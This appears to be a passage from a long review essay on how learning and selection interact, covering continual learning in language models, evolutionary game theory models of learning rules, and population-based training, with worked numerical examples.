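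The losses on unchanged facts are also uncertain. Harrington and colleagues made a cleaner version of the Wikipedia test, which gave partial credit for nearly correct answers and excluded edits that only reformatted a page. On this version, self-distillation no longer damaged unchanged facts, but it did not teach the model the new ones either. They conclude that text alone is insufficient in most of these settings, but warn that larger models, or models that reason before answering, may behave differently.

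A company can also update text and weights together. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternated between improving a model's prompts and training its weights by reinforcement learning. After every six weight updates, a program mutated a population of prompts and kept the ones that worked best on different problems. Selection is usually slower than learning in biology, but here selection among prompts was faster than learning in the weights.

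The combined method matched the best accuracy of reinforcement learning alone with a third of the training steps on two tasks and about 70% of the steps on a mathematics task. It also left the weights easier to train again. After the mathematics training, the researchers trained both models on a fact-checking task with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model previously trained by reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% accuracy within 40 steps and stayed there, while the model trained with the combined method learned almost as well as an untrained copy. These results suggest that in-context adaptation can help later learning in the weights, as the Baldwin hypothesis would suggest. But the prompt-improving program also received written feedback on the model's mistakes, which ordinary reinforcement learning did not use, and this may explain some of the faster learning.

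### Pretrained models that can keep learning

A model's ability to learn from further training also depends on its *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. This ability is a property of the weights, separate from in-context learning, and Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) call it "plasticity" in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They pretrained models of up to four billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and safety training. Models pretrained with more than the usual decay of 0.1 did better after fine-tuning.

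In one group of models, those that came out of pretraining slightly worse ended up better.

| Weight decay in pretraining | Prediction error after pretraining | Performance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.6088 | lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | best of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | better than at 0.1 |

A developer who chose among these models by their error after pretraining would pick the one that gains least from further training. Why stronger decay helps is not settled. It made information inside the models easier to extract and reduced overfitting to the pretraining text, and Han and colleagues suggest that either effect could help. They expect the advantage to matter less for very large models or very long pretraining, where a lower initial error may matter more. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), a summary for Harvard's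 Kempner Institute, they ask whether developers could measure plasticity with little compute, since the only test they have is to fine-tune every candidate.

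## Players of simple games who inherit how they learn

A developer that chose pretrained models by how much they gain from fine-tuning would be selecting for the ability to learn. Economists and biologists model this kind of selection among players of games, whose success also depends on what the other players learn. Players inherit dispositions, such as what they want or how strongly they react to payoffs. They then learn how to act with one another, and once their behavior settles, their payoffs determine which dispositions spread.

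Economists call this the *indirect evolutionary approach*, because selection acts on behaviour only through the dispositions that produce it. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed it in 1992. The survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) explains that modellers usually assume behaviour adapts faster than preferences, which is another case of timescale separation. Players usually settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

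### When selection favours something other than self-interest

Players may not evolve to want high payoffs, even when payoffs determine who spreads. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y has a payoff of (10 − y/2)x − x², so each person's effort makes the other's less productive. If both want the highest payoff for themselves, each settles at an effort of 4 and earns 16.

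Suppose that a few people are spiteful, and care about their own payoff minus half of the other person's. A spiteful fisher facing an ordinary one raises their effort to 4.52. The ordinary fisher's effort now brings in less, so they cut it to 3.87. The spiteful fisher earns 16.02 and the ordinary one 14.98. Spite therefore spreads when it is rare, even though selection rewards only a person's own payoff. It doesn't take over, because two spiteful fishers earn only 14.81 each, less than an ordinary fisher earns against a spiteful one. If these are the only two types, the spiteful share stops growing at about 13%.

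The spiteful fisher gains only because the other person backs down, and Alger assumes that both know each other's preferences. According to Alger and Weibull, selection favours plain self-interest when preferences are private and people meet at random in a large population. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) cites a similar result by Eddie Dekel and colleagues. In that result, only outcomes with the highest joint payoff could survive when players could see one another's preferences, and self-interest did well when preferences were hidden.

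Learning can have a similar effect even when players can't see each other's preferences. A player who adjusts to what their partner does will respond to unusual behavior whether or not they know the reason for it.

### Inheriting a sensitivity to payoffs

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied a disposition that affects only learning. They call it *payoff sensitivity*, and it measures how strongly differences in payoff influence a player's choices. Two players meet many times in a game with these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

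| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −B |
| Defect | 1 − A | 0 |

The signs of A and B determine the type of game.

- If A is negative and B positive, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Defecting always pays more, although both players would earn more if both cooperated.
- If both are negative, it is a *snowdrift game*, in which the best choice is the opposite of the partner's.
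- If both are positive, it is a *stag hunt*, in which the best choice is the same as the partner's.

At each step, one player, picked at random, compares their current payoff π with the payoff π′ that the other choice would have brought. They switch with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))),

where β is their payoff sensitivity. At β = 0 the decision is a coin toss. If switching would bring an extra 0.5, a player switches 73% of the time at β = 2 and 92% of the time at β = 5. As β grows, the player almost always takes the better option.

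Over many steps, the pair spends a fixed share of its time in each of the four possible outcomes. These shares are the *stationary distribution*. When both players have the same β, Couto and colleagues show that the shares of mutual cooperation, the two mixed outcomes and mutual defection are in the proportions

e^(Aβ) : 1 : 1 : e^(Bβ).

In a prisoner's dilemma with A = −0.5 and B = 0.5, the four numbers at β = 2 are 0.37, 1, 1 and 2.72. They add up to 5.09, so both players defect 2.72/5.09 = 53% of the time. At β = 5, the last number rises to 12.18 and the total to 14.26, so both defect 85% of the time. Better learners cooperate less because they more often find the choice that benefits them individually.

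To see which sensitivity spreads, Couto and colleagues test for *invasion*. Suppose that everyone has sensitivity x and a rare mutant has sensitivity y. The mutant nearly always meets residents, so it can spread if

s = (payoff of y against x) − (payoff of x against x)

is positive. Calculating the first term usually requires a longer formula, because the two players differ. In this example it is simple, because defecting brings an extra 0.5 whatever the partner does. Each player then defects at their own rate, 73% of the time at β = 2 and 92% at β = 5, which gives these average payoffs:

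| Own sensitivity | Partner's sensitivity 2 | Partner's sensitivity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

Players with sensitivity 2 earn 0.27 with one another. A mutant with sensitivity 5 earns 0.37 among them, so it spreads. A mutant with sensitivity 2 cannot spread among players with sensitivity 5, because the higher sensitivity is better against either partner. But once everyone has sensitivity 5, they earn 0.08, less than the 0.27 they earned with sensitivity 2 and the 0.50 that players would earn by tossing a coin every time.

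Couto and colleagues found this pattern in most prisoner's dilemmas, with sensitivity rising without limit and average payoffs falling. The exceptions are games where defecting against a cooperator brings only a small gain. In those games, cooperating makes the partner more likely to cooperate occasionally, and sensitivity can settle at a finite value.

### How a noisy learner gains from a responsive partner

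In Couto and colleagues' example, a snowdrift game, A is −0.5 and B is −0.1. A defector earns 1.5 against a cooperator, who earns 0.1. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. In both equilibria, one player defects and the other cooperates, and each would rather be the defector. Couto and colleagues' switching rule gives the following average payoffs for a noisy learner with sensitivity 2 and a responsive one with sensitivity 16.

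| Own sensitivity | Partner's sensitivity 2 | Partner's sensitivity 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| 16 | 0.628 | 0.727 |

Each player does better when their sensitivity is the opposite of their partner's. When the two types meet, the noisy learner earns 0.735 and the responsive one earns 0.628.

Suppose the noisy learner is stuck as the cooperator, earning 0.1. They would lose only 0.1 by switching, so when their turn comes they switch 45% of the time. Now both players defect and earn nothing. The responsive partner can earn 0.1 by cooperating and, when their turn comes, switches 83% of the time. The noisy learner is now the defector and earns 1.5. The reverse change is less common, because the noisy learner would have to give up 0.5 and does so only 27% of the time. In the long run, the pair spends 42% of its time in the outcome that favors the noisy learner and 35% in the one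 that favors the responsive learner. The noisy learner gains this advantage without planning, by leaving the worse arrangement more often than the better one while the partner adapts.

In the simulations, sensitivity in this game started at zero, rose, and settled at about the calculated value of 5.58. Learners slightly noisier or more responsive than that could not invade. Couto and colleagues did not need to assume that precise learning takes more effort, as many explanations of imperfect learning do. But the advantages in the table are only about 0.01, so selection is weak. Two individuals compete for each chance to reproduce, and an advantage of 0.01 gives a 57% chance of winning. The simulated populations had at least 10,000 members, and chance would matter more in small ones.

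The stag hunt had a different outcome when A was smaller than B. Defecting is then the safer choice, because against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, it earns (1 − A)/2 on average, while cooperating earns (1 − B)/2. Two equally responsive learners mostly end up defecting together and earn nothing. If one is noisy instead, the pair sometimes reaches mutual cooperation, because the responsive partner follows when the noisy one happens to cooperate.

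In Couto and colleagues' simulated example, sensitivity first moved to 3.01. At that value, both noisier mutants and more responsive ones could invade, and the population split into a type that chose almost at random and a type that reacted strongly to its partner's choices. The split raised both individual and population payoffs. When A was larger than B, cooperation was the safer choice, so rising sensitivity increased cooperation and the population did not split.

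These results come from one learning rule, which assumes that a player knows what payoff the other choice would have given. Couto and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other rules, including two kinds of reinforcement learning and a rule in which players respond to their partner's past choices. Which mutants could invade which residents sometimes differed considerably between rules. But under every rule, sensitivity settled at a finite value in some games, mostly those with more than one equilibrium. The values 5.58 and 3.01 are therefore specific to the rule and the payoffs, but the advantage of noise in some games is more general.

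All these payoffs are averages over an unlimited number of steps. Even in the simulations of evolution, each player's payoff comes from the formula for the stationary distribution, so learning has always finished before selection acts. The advantages could change if learners interacted only briefly.

### Learners that a partner can teach

A player can gain from an adaptive partner through noise, or deliberately, by choosing moves that lead the partner to learn something useful to the player. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) shows that this deliberate strategy undermines a class of learning rules.

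Schipper considers *uncoupled* rules, in which a player uses their own payoffs and what others do, but not the others' payoffs. Researchers have found uncoupled rules that eventually lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game with a finite number of choices. If people used one of these rules, it would explain how they reach the equilibria that economic models assume. He asks whether anyone would have a reason to keep using such a rule if everyone else did.

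His counterexample consists of two games between Rowena and Colin. The second resembles two firms deciding how much to produce, and the labels below reflect this. Rowena's payoff is listed first.

| Rowena's choice | Colin produces little | Colin produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output, either game | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| High output, first game | 17, 7 | 14, 6 |
| High output, second game | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

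In the first game, Rowena does better with high output whatever Colin does. Colin's best response is to produce little, so in equilibrium Rowena earns 17 and Colin earns 7. In the second game, Rowena always does better with normal output. Colin then also produces the normal amount, and each earns 13.

Colin's payoffs are the same in both games, so if he uses an uncoupled rule, he can tell the games apart only by what Rowena does. If she plays the second game exactly as she would play the first, Colin learns to produce little. Rowena then earns 15 instead of 13, and Colin earns 7 instead of 13. Schipper calls this *strategic teaching*.

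No uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium in every game can be *evolutionarily stable*, meaning able to resist every rare mutant. Suppose that everyone in a population uses such a rule, and a mutant uses the same rule except that in games like the second one it behaves as if it were playing the first. While the mutant is rare, it nearly always meets residents. It earns more than they do in those games and the same in all others, so its average payoff is higher and it spreads. Schipper assumes, as Couto and colleagues do, that evolution is slow enough that only long-run payoffs matter.

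The result still holds if we limit the rule to games with two players and two choices each, or to games with only one equilibrium. It also holds under some weaker definitions of settled behaviour. Schipper found two exceptions. The first is games in which each player can find their best choice from their own payoffs alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The second is games in which one outcome is best for everyone, so nobody has a reason to teach the others anything different.

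The argument doesn't predict which rules would replace the unstable ones, and it doesn't apply to rules that don't reach equilibrium in every game, such as the noisy rule with finite sensitivity. It also gives the mutant an advantage without explaining how a real player would discover it. Schipper cites some evidence that people can. In an experiment by Peter Duersch and colleagues, people played a production game against a computer that always gave the best response to their previous move. One participant found a repeating cycle of four output levels that earned more, on average, than a firm could earn by committing to its output first. Schipper notes that this cycle was very close to the best possible one. The result shows that such teaching is possible, but one participant isn't enough to show that it is common.

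A supplier's agent could do the same to a purchasing agent that learns only from its own results. If the supplier's agent refused every low offer for long enough, the purchasing agent might learn to stop making them.

### Learning that opens the way to cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemmas that Couto and colleagues studied, better learning mostly led to less cooperation. Tanabe and Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, found the opposite for learners who compare their payoffs with a changing standard.

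Their simulation has 500 players, and each plays 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with every other. Two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors 2 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. Each player has an *aspiration level*, the payoff they regard as good enough. If they earn more than this, they tend to repeat their last choice, and if they earn less, they tend to change it. The aspiration level also moves towards recent payoffs according to

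new aspiration = (1 − h) × old aspiration + h × payoff,

where h is the learning rate. Players inherit their starting aspiration level and their learning rate but nothing that they learn. They begin afresh with every new opponent, and in 2% of rounds, on average, a player accidentally makes the wrong choice.

Without learning, h is zero and the aspiration level never changes. A player whose level lies between 2 and 4 then follows a strategy called *Pavlov*, and is satisfied by mutual cooperation but not by mutual defection. Two Pavlov players soon start cooperating, and do so again after a mistake. Tanabe and Masuda began with players whose aspirations were below zero, so any payoff satisfied them and they kept defecting. Their analysis showed that selection could raise inherited aspirations to about 2 but no further, however, because a rare Pavlov player among such defectors earns less than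 they do.

With learning, a single mistake can change what both players expect. Suppose that two players with h = 0.1 have been defecting for so long that both aspire to 2. Then Player 1 cooperates by accident. If players always repeat a satisfying choice and always change a disappointing one, the next rounds go as follows:

| Round | Player 1's choice, payoff and new aspiration | Player 2's choice, payoff and new aspiration |
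|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates by mistake, 0, 1.80 | defects, 5, 2.30 |
| 2 | defects, 2, 1.82 | defects, 2, 2.27 |
| 3 | defects, 5, 2.14 | cooperates, 0, 2.04 |
| 4 | defects, 2, 2.12 | defects, 2, 2.04 |
| 5 | cooperates, 4, 2.31 | cooperates, 4, 2.23 |

The payoff of 5 raises Player 2's aspiration, so Player 2 is no longer satisfied with mutual defection. Player 2 tries cooperating, which raises Player 1's aspiration. By round 4 both are dissatisfied with defecting, and they switch together. The process depends on slow learning. If h were above about 0.18, Player 2's aspiration would fall below 2 after the payoff of zero in round 3, and the pair would not reach cooperation in this way.

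Selection can act on the difference between learners and non-learners, and the simulations went through three stages. First, the learning rate rose from zero, because learners ended up cooperating with one another. This took about 25,700 generations on average. Next, inherited aspirations rose slowly towards 2, because learners who started closer to 2 needed fewer rounds to begin cooperating. Inherited aspirations passed 2 after about 376,000 generations. Only one player in 500 adopts another's inherited values per generation, so this is roughly 750 replacements of the whole population. Finally, players born with an aspiration above 2 took over quickly, because they cooperated from the start, while Tanabe and Masuda estimate that learners with lower aspirations took about 100 rounds to begin cooperating. The learning rate fell at almost the same time.

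Learning therefore created a fitness gradient towards cooperation, as it did towards the correct wiring in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. In both cases, the gradient existed only because learning took up part of a lifetime.

After cooperation was established, the learning rate drifted up and down because it no longer made much difference. When Tanabe and Masuda applied a small penalty for a high learning rate, the rate rose and then fell, as one would expect from genetic assimilation. This happened in all five runs at each moderate penalty they tried. At higher penalties, the learning rate often did not rise enough.

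Cooperation also depended on how often players made mistakes. Without mistakes, the low-aspiration learners would never have left mutual defection, but if players made mistakes in 10% of rounds, Pavlov players could no longer resist defectors. Tanabe and Masuda ran each setting five times, and in one setting a run had not reached cooperation after two million generations. They also chose a sensitivity to payoffs that they knew would support cooperation, rather than letting the sensitivity evolve.

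### Reinforcement learners that inherit their rewards

In the models so far, each player inherits one or two numbers. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to neural-network agents that learn from reward in a small video game. The agents inherit part of their reward function.

Five agents at a time play one of two games for 1,000 steps. In *Cleanup*, they earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In *Harvest*, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents who pick as fast as they can soon destroy the apple supply. In both games, an agent can also give up a point to take 50 points from another agent.

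Each agent has a *policy network*, which chooses its actions, and in most versions a small *reward network*, which adds an internal reward to the points from the game. The reward network receives the number of points each of the five players has earned recently. An agent's internal reward could therefore evolve to rise when other agents do well, or to fall when the agent is ahead of them. The policy network learns from the sum of the game points and the internal reward, while the reward network changes only through mutation and selection.

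Wang and colleagues compared ways of grouping the agents and of assigning the reward networks. Policies always competed on their own agent's points, and so did reward networks unless all five players shared one.

| How agents meet | Reward network | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | none | about 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| At random | one per agent | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
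| Cooperative agents together | none | the same as at random with none |
| Cooperative agents together | one per agent | very high in both |
| At random | one shared by all five, selected on the group's points | about as high as the row above |

When each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, selection favoured selfish rewards. An agent that enjoyed others' success might clean while the rest ate apples, and so lose out to them. Grouping agents by how cooperative they had recently been removed this disadvantage, because cooperators mostly met other cooperators, but it needs a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which agents outside a simulation rarely have. Sharing one reward network among all five players didn't require such a measure. Since the players had the same internal rewards, none could get ahead by exploiting others with more generous ones, and the networks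 that led groups to do well spread.

The shared networks also did about as well as an earlier version with a hand-designed dislike of inequality. The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to find others' success rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need something more complex, possibly to stop agents from taking too many apples. But the agents could see one another's rewards perfectly, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

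This experiment separates learning from selection less cleanly than the models of simple games do. The policy weights change at least once every 100 steps. Selection starts only after a burn-in of four million steps, or 4,000 games, so that there are enough results to judge each network. A network's fitness is a running average over roughly its last thousand games.

When a policy does well, the program copies its trained weights, which is Lamarckian inheritance. The reward networks are closer to ordinary genes. A policy doesn't start learning from scratch when its population's rewards change, and its learning never really finishes. With shared reward networks, the program draws a reward network for each game, so a policy may learn under different internal rewards from one game to the next.

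One comparison suggests that unfinished learning can interfere with selection. In one variant, the reward network took in the points each agent expected to earn soon instead of those it had already earned. With shared networks, this variant still beat the agents without internal rewards, but it usually did worse than the original and was less stable. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the expectations are useless until the agents have learned to predict their own scores. They didn't vary the length of the burn-in, so the experiment can't show how much agents need to learn before selection acts on them.

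## Selection that acts before learning has finished

In Couto and colleagues' model, every pair of players learns for an unlimited time before selection compares their payoffs. But a company that tries two agents for a week and keeps the better one may see only a handful of results from each, or results from before either has learned the job. Selecting this early can reverse the outcome, even among players that never learn.

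### Too few games to tell who does best

Models of evolving players usually assume that everyone plays everyone else, or plays often enough for luck to average out, before anyone reproduces. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006) drops this assumption. Each player in its population either always cooperates or always defects. In each cycle, s randomly drawn pairs play one game each. One player is then chosen with probability proportional to its earnings in that cycle, and a copy of it replaces a random member of the population. Payoffs reset to zero before the next cycle. The model agrees with the replicator equation when s is very large, but when s is 1, selection follows every game.

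The effect is easiest to see in the *harmony game*, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. In a simplified version, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A cooperator paired with a defector earns 0.25, and the defector earns 0.75.

Let x be the share of cooperators, and let one pair play in each cycle. With probability x² both players cooperate, and the program copies a cooperator. With probability 2x(1 − x) the pair is mixed, and the program copies the cooperator a quarter of the time, since the cooperator earned 0.25 of the total of 1. Two defectors both have zero, so the program copies one of them at random. The chance that it copies a cooperator is therefore

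x² + 2x(1 − x) × ¼ = 0.5x + 0.5x².

This is less than x for every share between 0 and 1. If half the players cooperate, the program copies a cooperator 37.5% of the time but replaces one 50% of the time, so cooperation declines.

Cooperators do well in this game because they earn so much from one another. But when only one pair plays, the program compares the two partners and nobody else. Two cooperators who earn 1 each never compete with two defectors who earn nothing. Only mixed pairs matter, and in those the defector earns more. When more pairs play in each cycle, the comparison across pairs returns. These are the chances for a large population in which half the players cooperate:

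| Pairs that play in each cycle | Chance that the program copies a cooperator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 54.8% |
| Unlimited | 62.5% |

This example uses Roca and colleagues' rule, except that their defectors earn 0.01 from each other, so their program never has to choose between two players who both earned nothing. With one pair per cycle, this difference has no effect because their formula then contains only the two payoffs from mixed pairs. In a large population, that formula reduces to the expression above. In a population of 100 that starts with 90 cooperators, it gives cooperation less than a 2% chance of taking over.

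One study examined all twelve types of symmetric game with two players and two choices. Fast selection always favoured the strategy that earns more when the two strategies meet. In the prisoner's dilemma this only strengthens defection, but in other games it changes the predicted outcome.

| Game | Payoffs: both cooperate, cooperator against defector, defector against cooperator, both defect | Many pairs per cycle | One or a few pairs per cycle |
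|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 1, 0.25, 0.75, 0.01 | Cooperators take over from almost any start | Defectors take over unless nearly everyone cooperates |
| Stag hunt | 1, 0.01, 0.8, 0.2 | Cooperators take over if they start above about 49% | Defectors take over from higher and higher starting shares of cooperators, and at one pair from almost any start |
| Snowdrift | 1, 0.2, 1.8, 0.01 | The two types coexist for a very long time, with about 19% cooperators | Coexistence ends and defectors take over |

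The number of pairs needed to restore the usual prediction depends on the payoffs. In a population of 100, about ten pairs were enough in the harmony game, but the stag hunt needed about 100. Their later review, *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), found that the outcome of the harmony game switches at two or three pairs whether the population has ten members or a thousand. A modeller therefore can't judge from population size alone whether selection is slow enough.

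One objection is that only players who have played a game can reproduce, so there are very few candidates when s is small. Roca and colleagues tested this by giving every player a background fitness that didn't depend on the games. When background and games contributed about equally, the boundary in the stag hunt still moved in the defectors' favour, but less than it did without the background fitness. When the background was ten times as large, reproduction became almost random.

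The objection is stronger in the simplified harmony game. If one pair plays per cycle and all players equally share a background fitness of 1, the same calculation shows that cooperation grows when its share is below 75% and shrinks when it is above. Fast selection still prevents cooperators from taking over but no longer eliminates them.

### Selfish learners and the learning horizon

The same contrast between beating a partner and doing well as a pair appears when players learn. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) let two learning rules compete and varied how much learning takes place before selection compares them.

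Two players play a game of many rounds. Each player's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. From time to time, a player considers changing these probabilities by at most 0.1. A *selfish learner* makes the change if it would raise the learner's own payoff against the partner's current strategy.

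The rival rule is *fairness-mediated team learning*. A player who uses it sometimes adopts a change because it raises the total payoff of the pair, and sometimes because it narrows the gap between the two payoffs. If the gap is d, the player looks at the total with probability

ω = exp(−d²/2σ²),

and at the gap the rest of the time. The constant σ sets how much inequality the player tolerates. With σ = 0.1, the player always looks at the total when payoffs are equal, 61% of the time at a gap of 0.1, and about 1% of the time at a gap of 0.3.

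McAvoy and colleagues' main example is a *donation game*, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the partner gains 2. Two cooperators therefore earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. In 100,000 runs from random starting strategies, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6% of runs and both defecting in most of the rest. When at least one of the two used the team rule, they nearly always cooperated.

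The team rule changes which behavior gives the partner a higher payoff. When both players always defect, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner accepts changes that raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. The selfish partner keeps defecting and gets a higher payoff than the team learner. The team learner now accepts changes that reduce this difference, such as cooperating less often after the partner has defected. Once its cooperation depends strongly enough on the partner's, a selfish partner gets a higher payoff by cooperating. Two selfish learners who start from constant defection keep defecting, because neither can raise its own payoff with a small change.

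A learner needs to care about both the total payoff and equality. Against a selfish partner, a learner that cared only about the total usually ended up cooperating while the partner defected, and one that cared only about equality often settled for equal but low payoffs.

The advantage of the team rule varied between games. The table gives the share of runs that came close to the highest joint payoff.

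| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish learner, one team learner |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | over 99% |
| Stag hunt, two versions | 63% and 38% | 90% and 60% |
| Snowdrift, where mutual cooperation is best | 25% | 98% |
| Snowdrift, where taking turns is best | over 99% | over 99% |
| Hero game, where the players gain by choosing differently | over 99% | over 99% |

To see which rule spreads, McAvoy and colleagues measured the average payoffs of each pairing after n learning steps and put them into the replicator equation. They call n the *learning horizon*. In the donation game, the outcome changed twice as the horizon lengthened:

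- Below about 20 steps, selfish learning takes over. Everyone would earn more if all used the team rule, but a team learner gives up payoff at first, and its partner has not yet responded.
- Between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule is already common enough wins.
- Beyond about 60 steps, the team rule spreads even if only one player in a thousand uses it at the start.

After long learning, two selfish learners earn about 0.06 each on average, because they cooperate in only 6% of runs. Players in any pair that includes a team learner earn about 1. A rare team learner therefore earns about 1 while almost everyone else earns about 0.06. When 90% of players use the team rule, a selfish learner usually has a partner who makes cooperation worthwhile and earns about 0.91, so selection against the last selfish learners is weak.

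In every game studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as its team-learning partner. The selfish rule still dies out in the donation game because selection compares players across the whole population, and pairs of selfish learners do badly. If only one pair played before each selection step, as in the fastest version of Roca and colleagues' model, the team rule could never gain an advantage, however long the pair had learned. The outcome depends on both how long players learn and whom selection compares them with.

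A long horizon doesn't always remove selfish learning. In the hero game, and in the snowdrift game when taking turns is best, two selfish learners reach nearly the highest joint payoff, though often with unequal shares. The replicator equation uses only average payoffs, so the fairer learning rule gains nothing from its fairness. The two rules do almost equally well, and the selfish one can persist.

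These results compare only two rules, and a third might beat both. The team rule also requires a player to know whether a change would help or hurt the partner, which a real player may not be able to tell. McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for each game, mostly to maximise the team learner's payoff, although they report similar results with a single value of 0.25.

They also compared the two rules with data from an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a program, without knowing it was a program. People would have earned most by always cooperating against every version of the program. Extortionate versions took more than half of the gains from cooperation, and generous ones took less than half. Against the most generous version, cooperation rose from 31% in the first three rounds to 85% in the last three. Against the most extortionate one, it went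 from 31% to 33%, although cooperating brought the same financial gain. People who learned only from their own payoffs would have responded to both in the same way. This is evidence that people care about fairness, but it doesn't show that they use this rule.

### Replacing agents while they are still learning

The learning horizon gives every pair the same time to learn. In *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System*, Lesmana, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated a population without one, where some agents have long experience and others have just arrived.

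The population has 256 agents, and each repeatedly chooses between two actions. Every pair of agents has a fixed, random link. Some links reward both agents for choosing the same action and others for choosing differently, so no arrangement satisfies everyone. An agent keeps an estimated value for each action and updates it by

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest reward.

A high α means a short memory. Each agent has an *exploration level* between 0 and 2, which sets how often it picks the action it values less. At every step, the program removes the agent whose latest action has the lowest estimated value. A newcomer takes its position and links, starting with estimates of zero for both actions and a random exploration level. All agents then learn for two more rounds before the next removal.

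Selection strongly favours low exploration. Suppose an agent has learned that one action is worth 1 and the other −1. At an exploration level of 0.2, it picks the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, and at a level of 1, about once in eight. Selection depends on the action an agent has just taken, so it risks removal each time it tries the worse action, regardless of what it might learn.

With α at 0.75, agents that explored very little disappeared at about 8% of the average rate. Agents with exploration levels above about 0.8 disappeared at about 35 times the average rate and lasted around seven steps. New agents are equally likely to have any exploration level, so in the long run the share of agents at each level is proportional to how long agents at that level last. Levels below 0.33 became more common than among new agents, and higher levels became rarer.

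The population keeps some exploration and settles near the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. With little exploration, the agents freeze into one of many possible arrangements, which differs between runs. With a lot, they keep changing, and every run has the same long-run average. This boundary is the *edge of ergodicity breaking* in the title. Agents that hardly explore are removed mainly when a large cascade of changes among the others makes their fixed action a bad one. Such cascades are rare when the population changes too little. When it changes too much, some explorer nearly always has a lower score, which protects the agents that hardly explore until they become more common.

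Populations that started with high, mixed or fairly low exploration all reached an average exploration level of about 0.12 to 0.14. A population that started below 0.06 stayed near 0.05, so the starting level can determine the outcome.

Although the program evaluates agents on their latest action, the whole population benefits. At α = 0.75, the average reward was higher than in any population that learned with one fixed exploration level and no replacement. Lesmana and colleagues also gave a population without replacement the same mixture of exploration levels that had evolved, and that population did worse. The gain therefore comes from the replacements. Each one restarts the position that fits worst with the others, which can move the population out of a poor arrangement.

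Agents are most likely to be removed in their first steps because they start without experience. Newcomers choose at random at first, while settled agents earn about 1.46 per step on average. One agent in 256 is removed at each step, so the average lifetime is 256 steps, but 73% of removed agents had been there for ten steps or fewer. Selection therefore acts mostly on how agents perform at the start.

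To test how much the lost experience matters, Lesmana and colleagues let newcomers inherit from fitter agents. This did not significantly change the average reward at α = 0.75. At α = 0.9, where memory is shortest, the average fell to 1.38 when newcomers inherited nothing, and inheritance raised it to between 1.45 and 1.47. They credit the improvement to a warm start that makes replacement less disruptive. But passing on only the exploration level, with the learned values still reset to zero, also closed the gap, so the loss at α = 0.9 seems to come more from newcomers' unsuitable exploration levels than from forgotten values.

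This is less surprising given that the fittest agent's values describe its own position, which has different links from the newcomer's. No version passed on the values of the previous agent in the same position. A successor to the invoice agent would take over the same suppliers, so the old agent's notes would be much more useful to it.

### How far the pattern holds

In these models, early selection tends to reward quick gains and an advantage over a direct rival. Developers see the bias towards quick gains in *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a neural network at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best that have altered settings, such as a different learning rate. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) derive how this method behaves when learning settles before selection acts, but developers often select much sooner.

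*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger et al., 2025) studied population-based training on simulated control tasks. Lowering a network's learning rate often improves its results immediately, because the network refines what it already does, but makes it less likely to find a better approach later. Frequent selection therefore spreads low learning rates. It also fills the population with near-identical copies, and over long runs the method can do worse than choosing settings at random with no selection. This can happen even though the copies inherit the learned weights.

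Selecting less often also has a drawback, because poor networks use up training for longer. To address this, Doulazmi and colleagues divided 32 networks into four groups that select at different intervals, the longest 50 times the shortest. When a network from a slower group beats one from a faster group, the faster group can copy both its weights and its settings. Slower groups can copy only weights from faster ones, which protects them from settings that help only briefly. This improved both long-run results and training efficiency.

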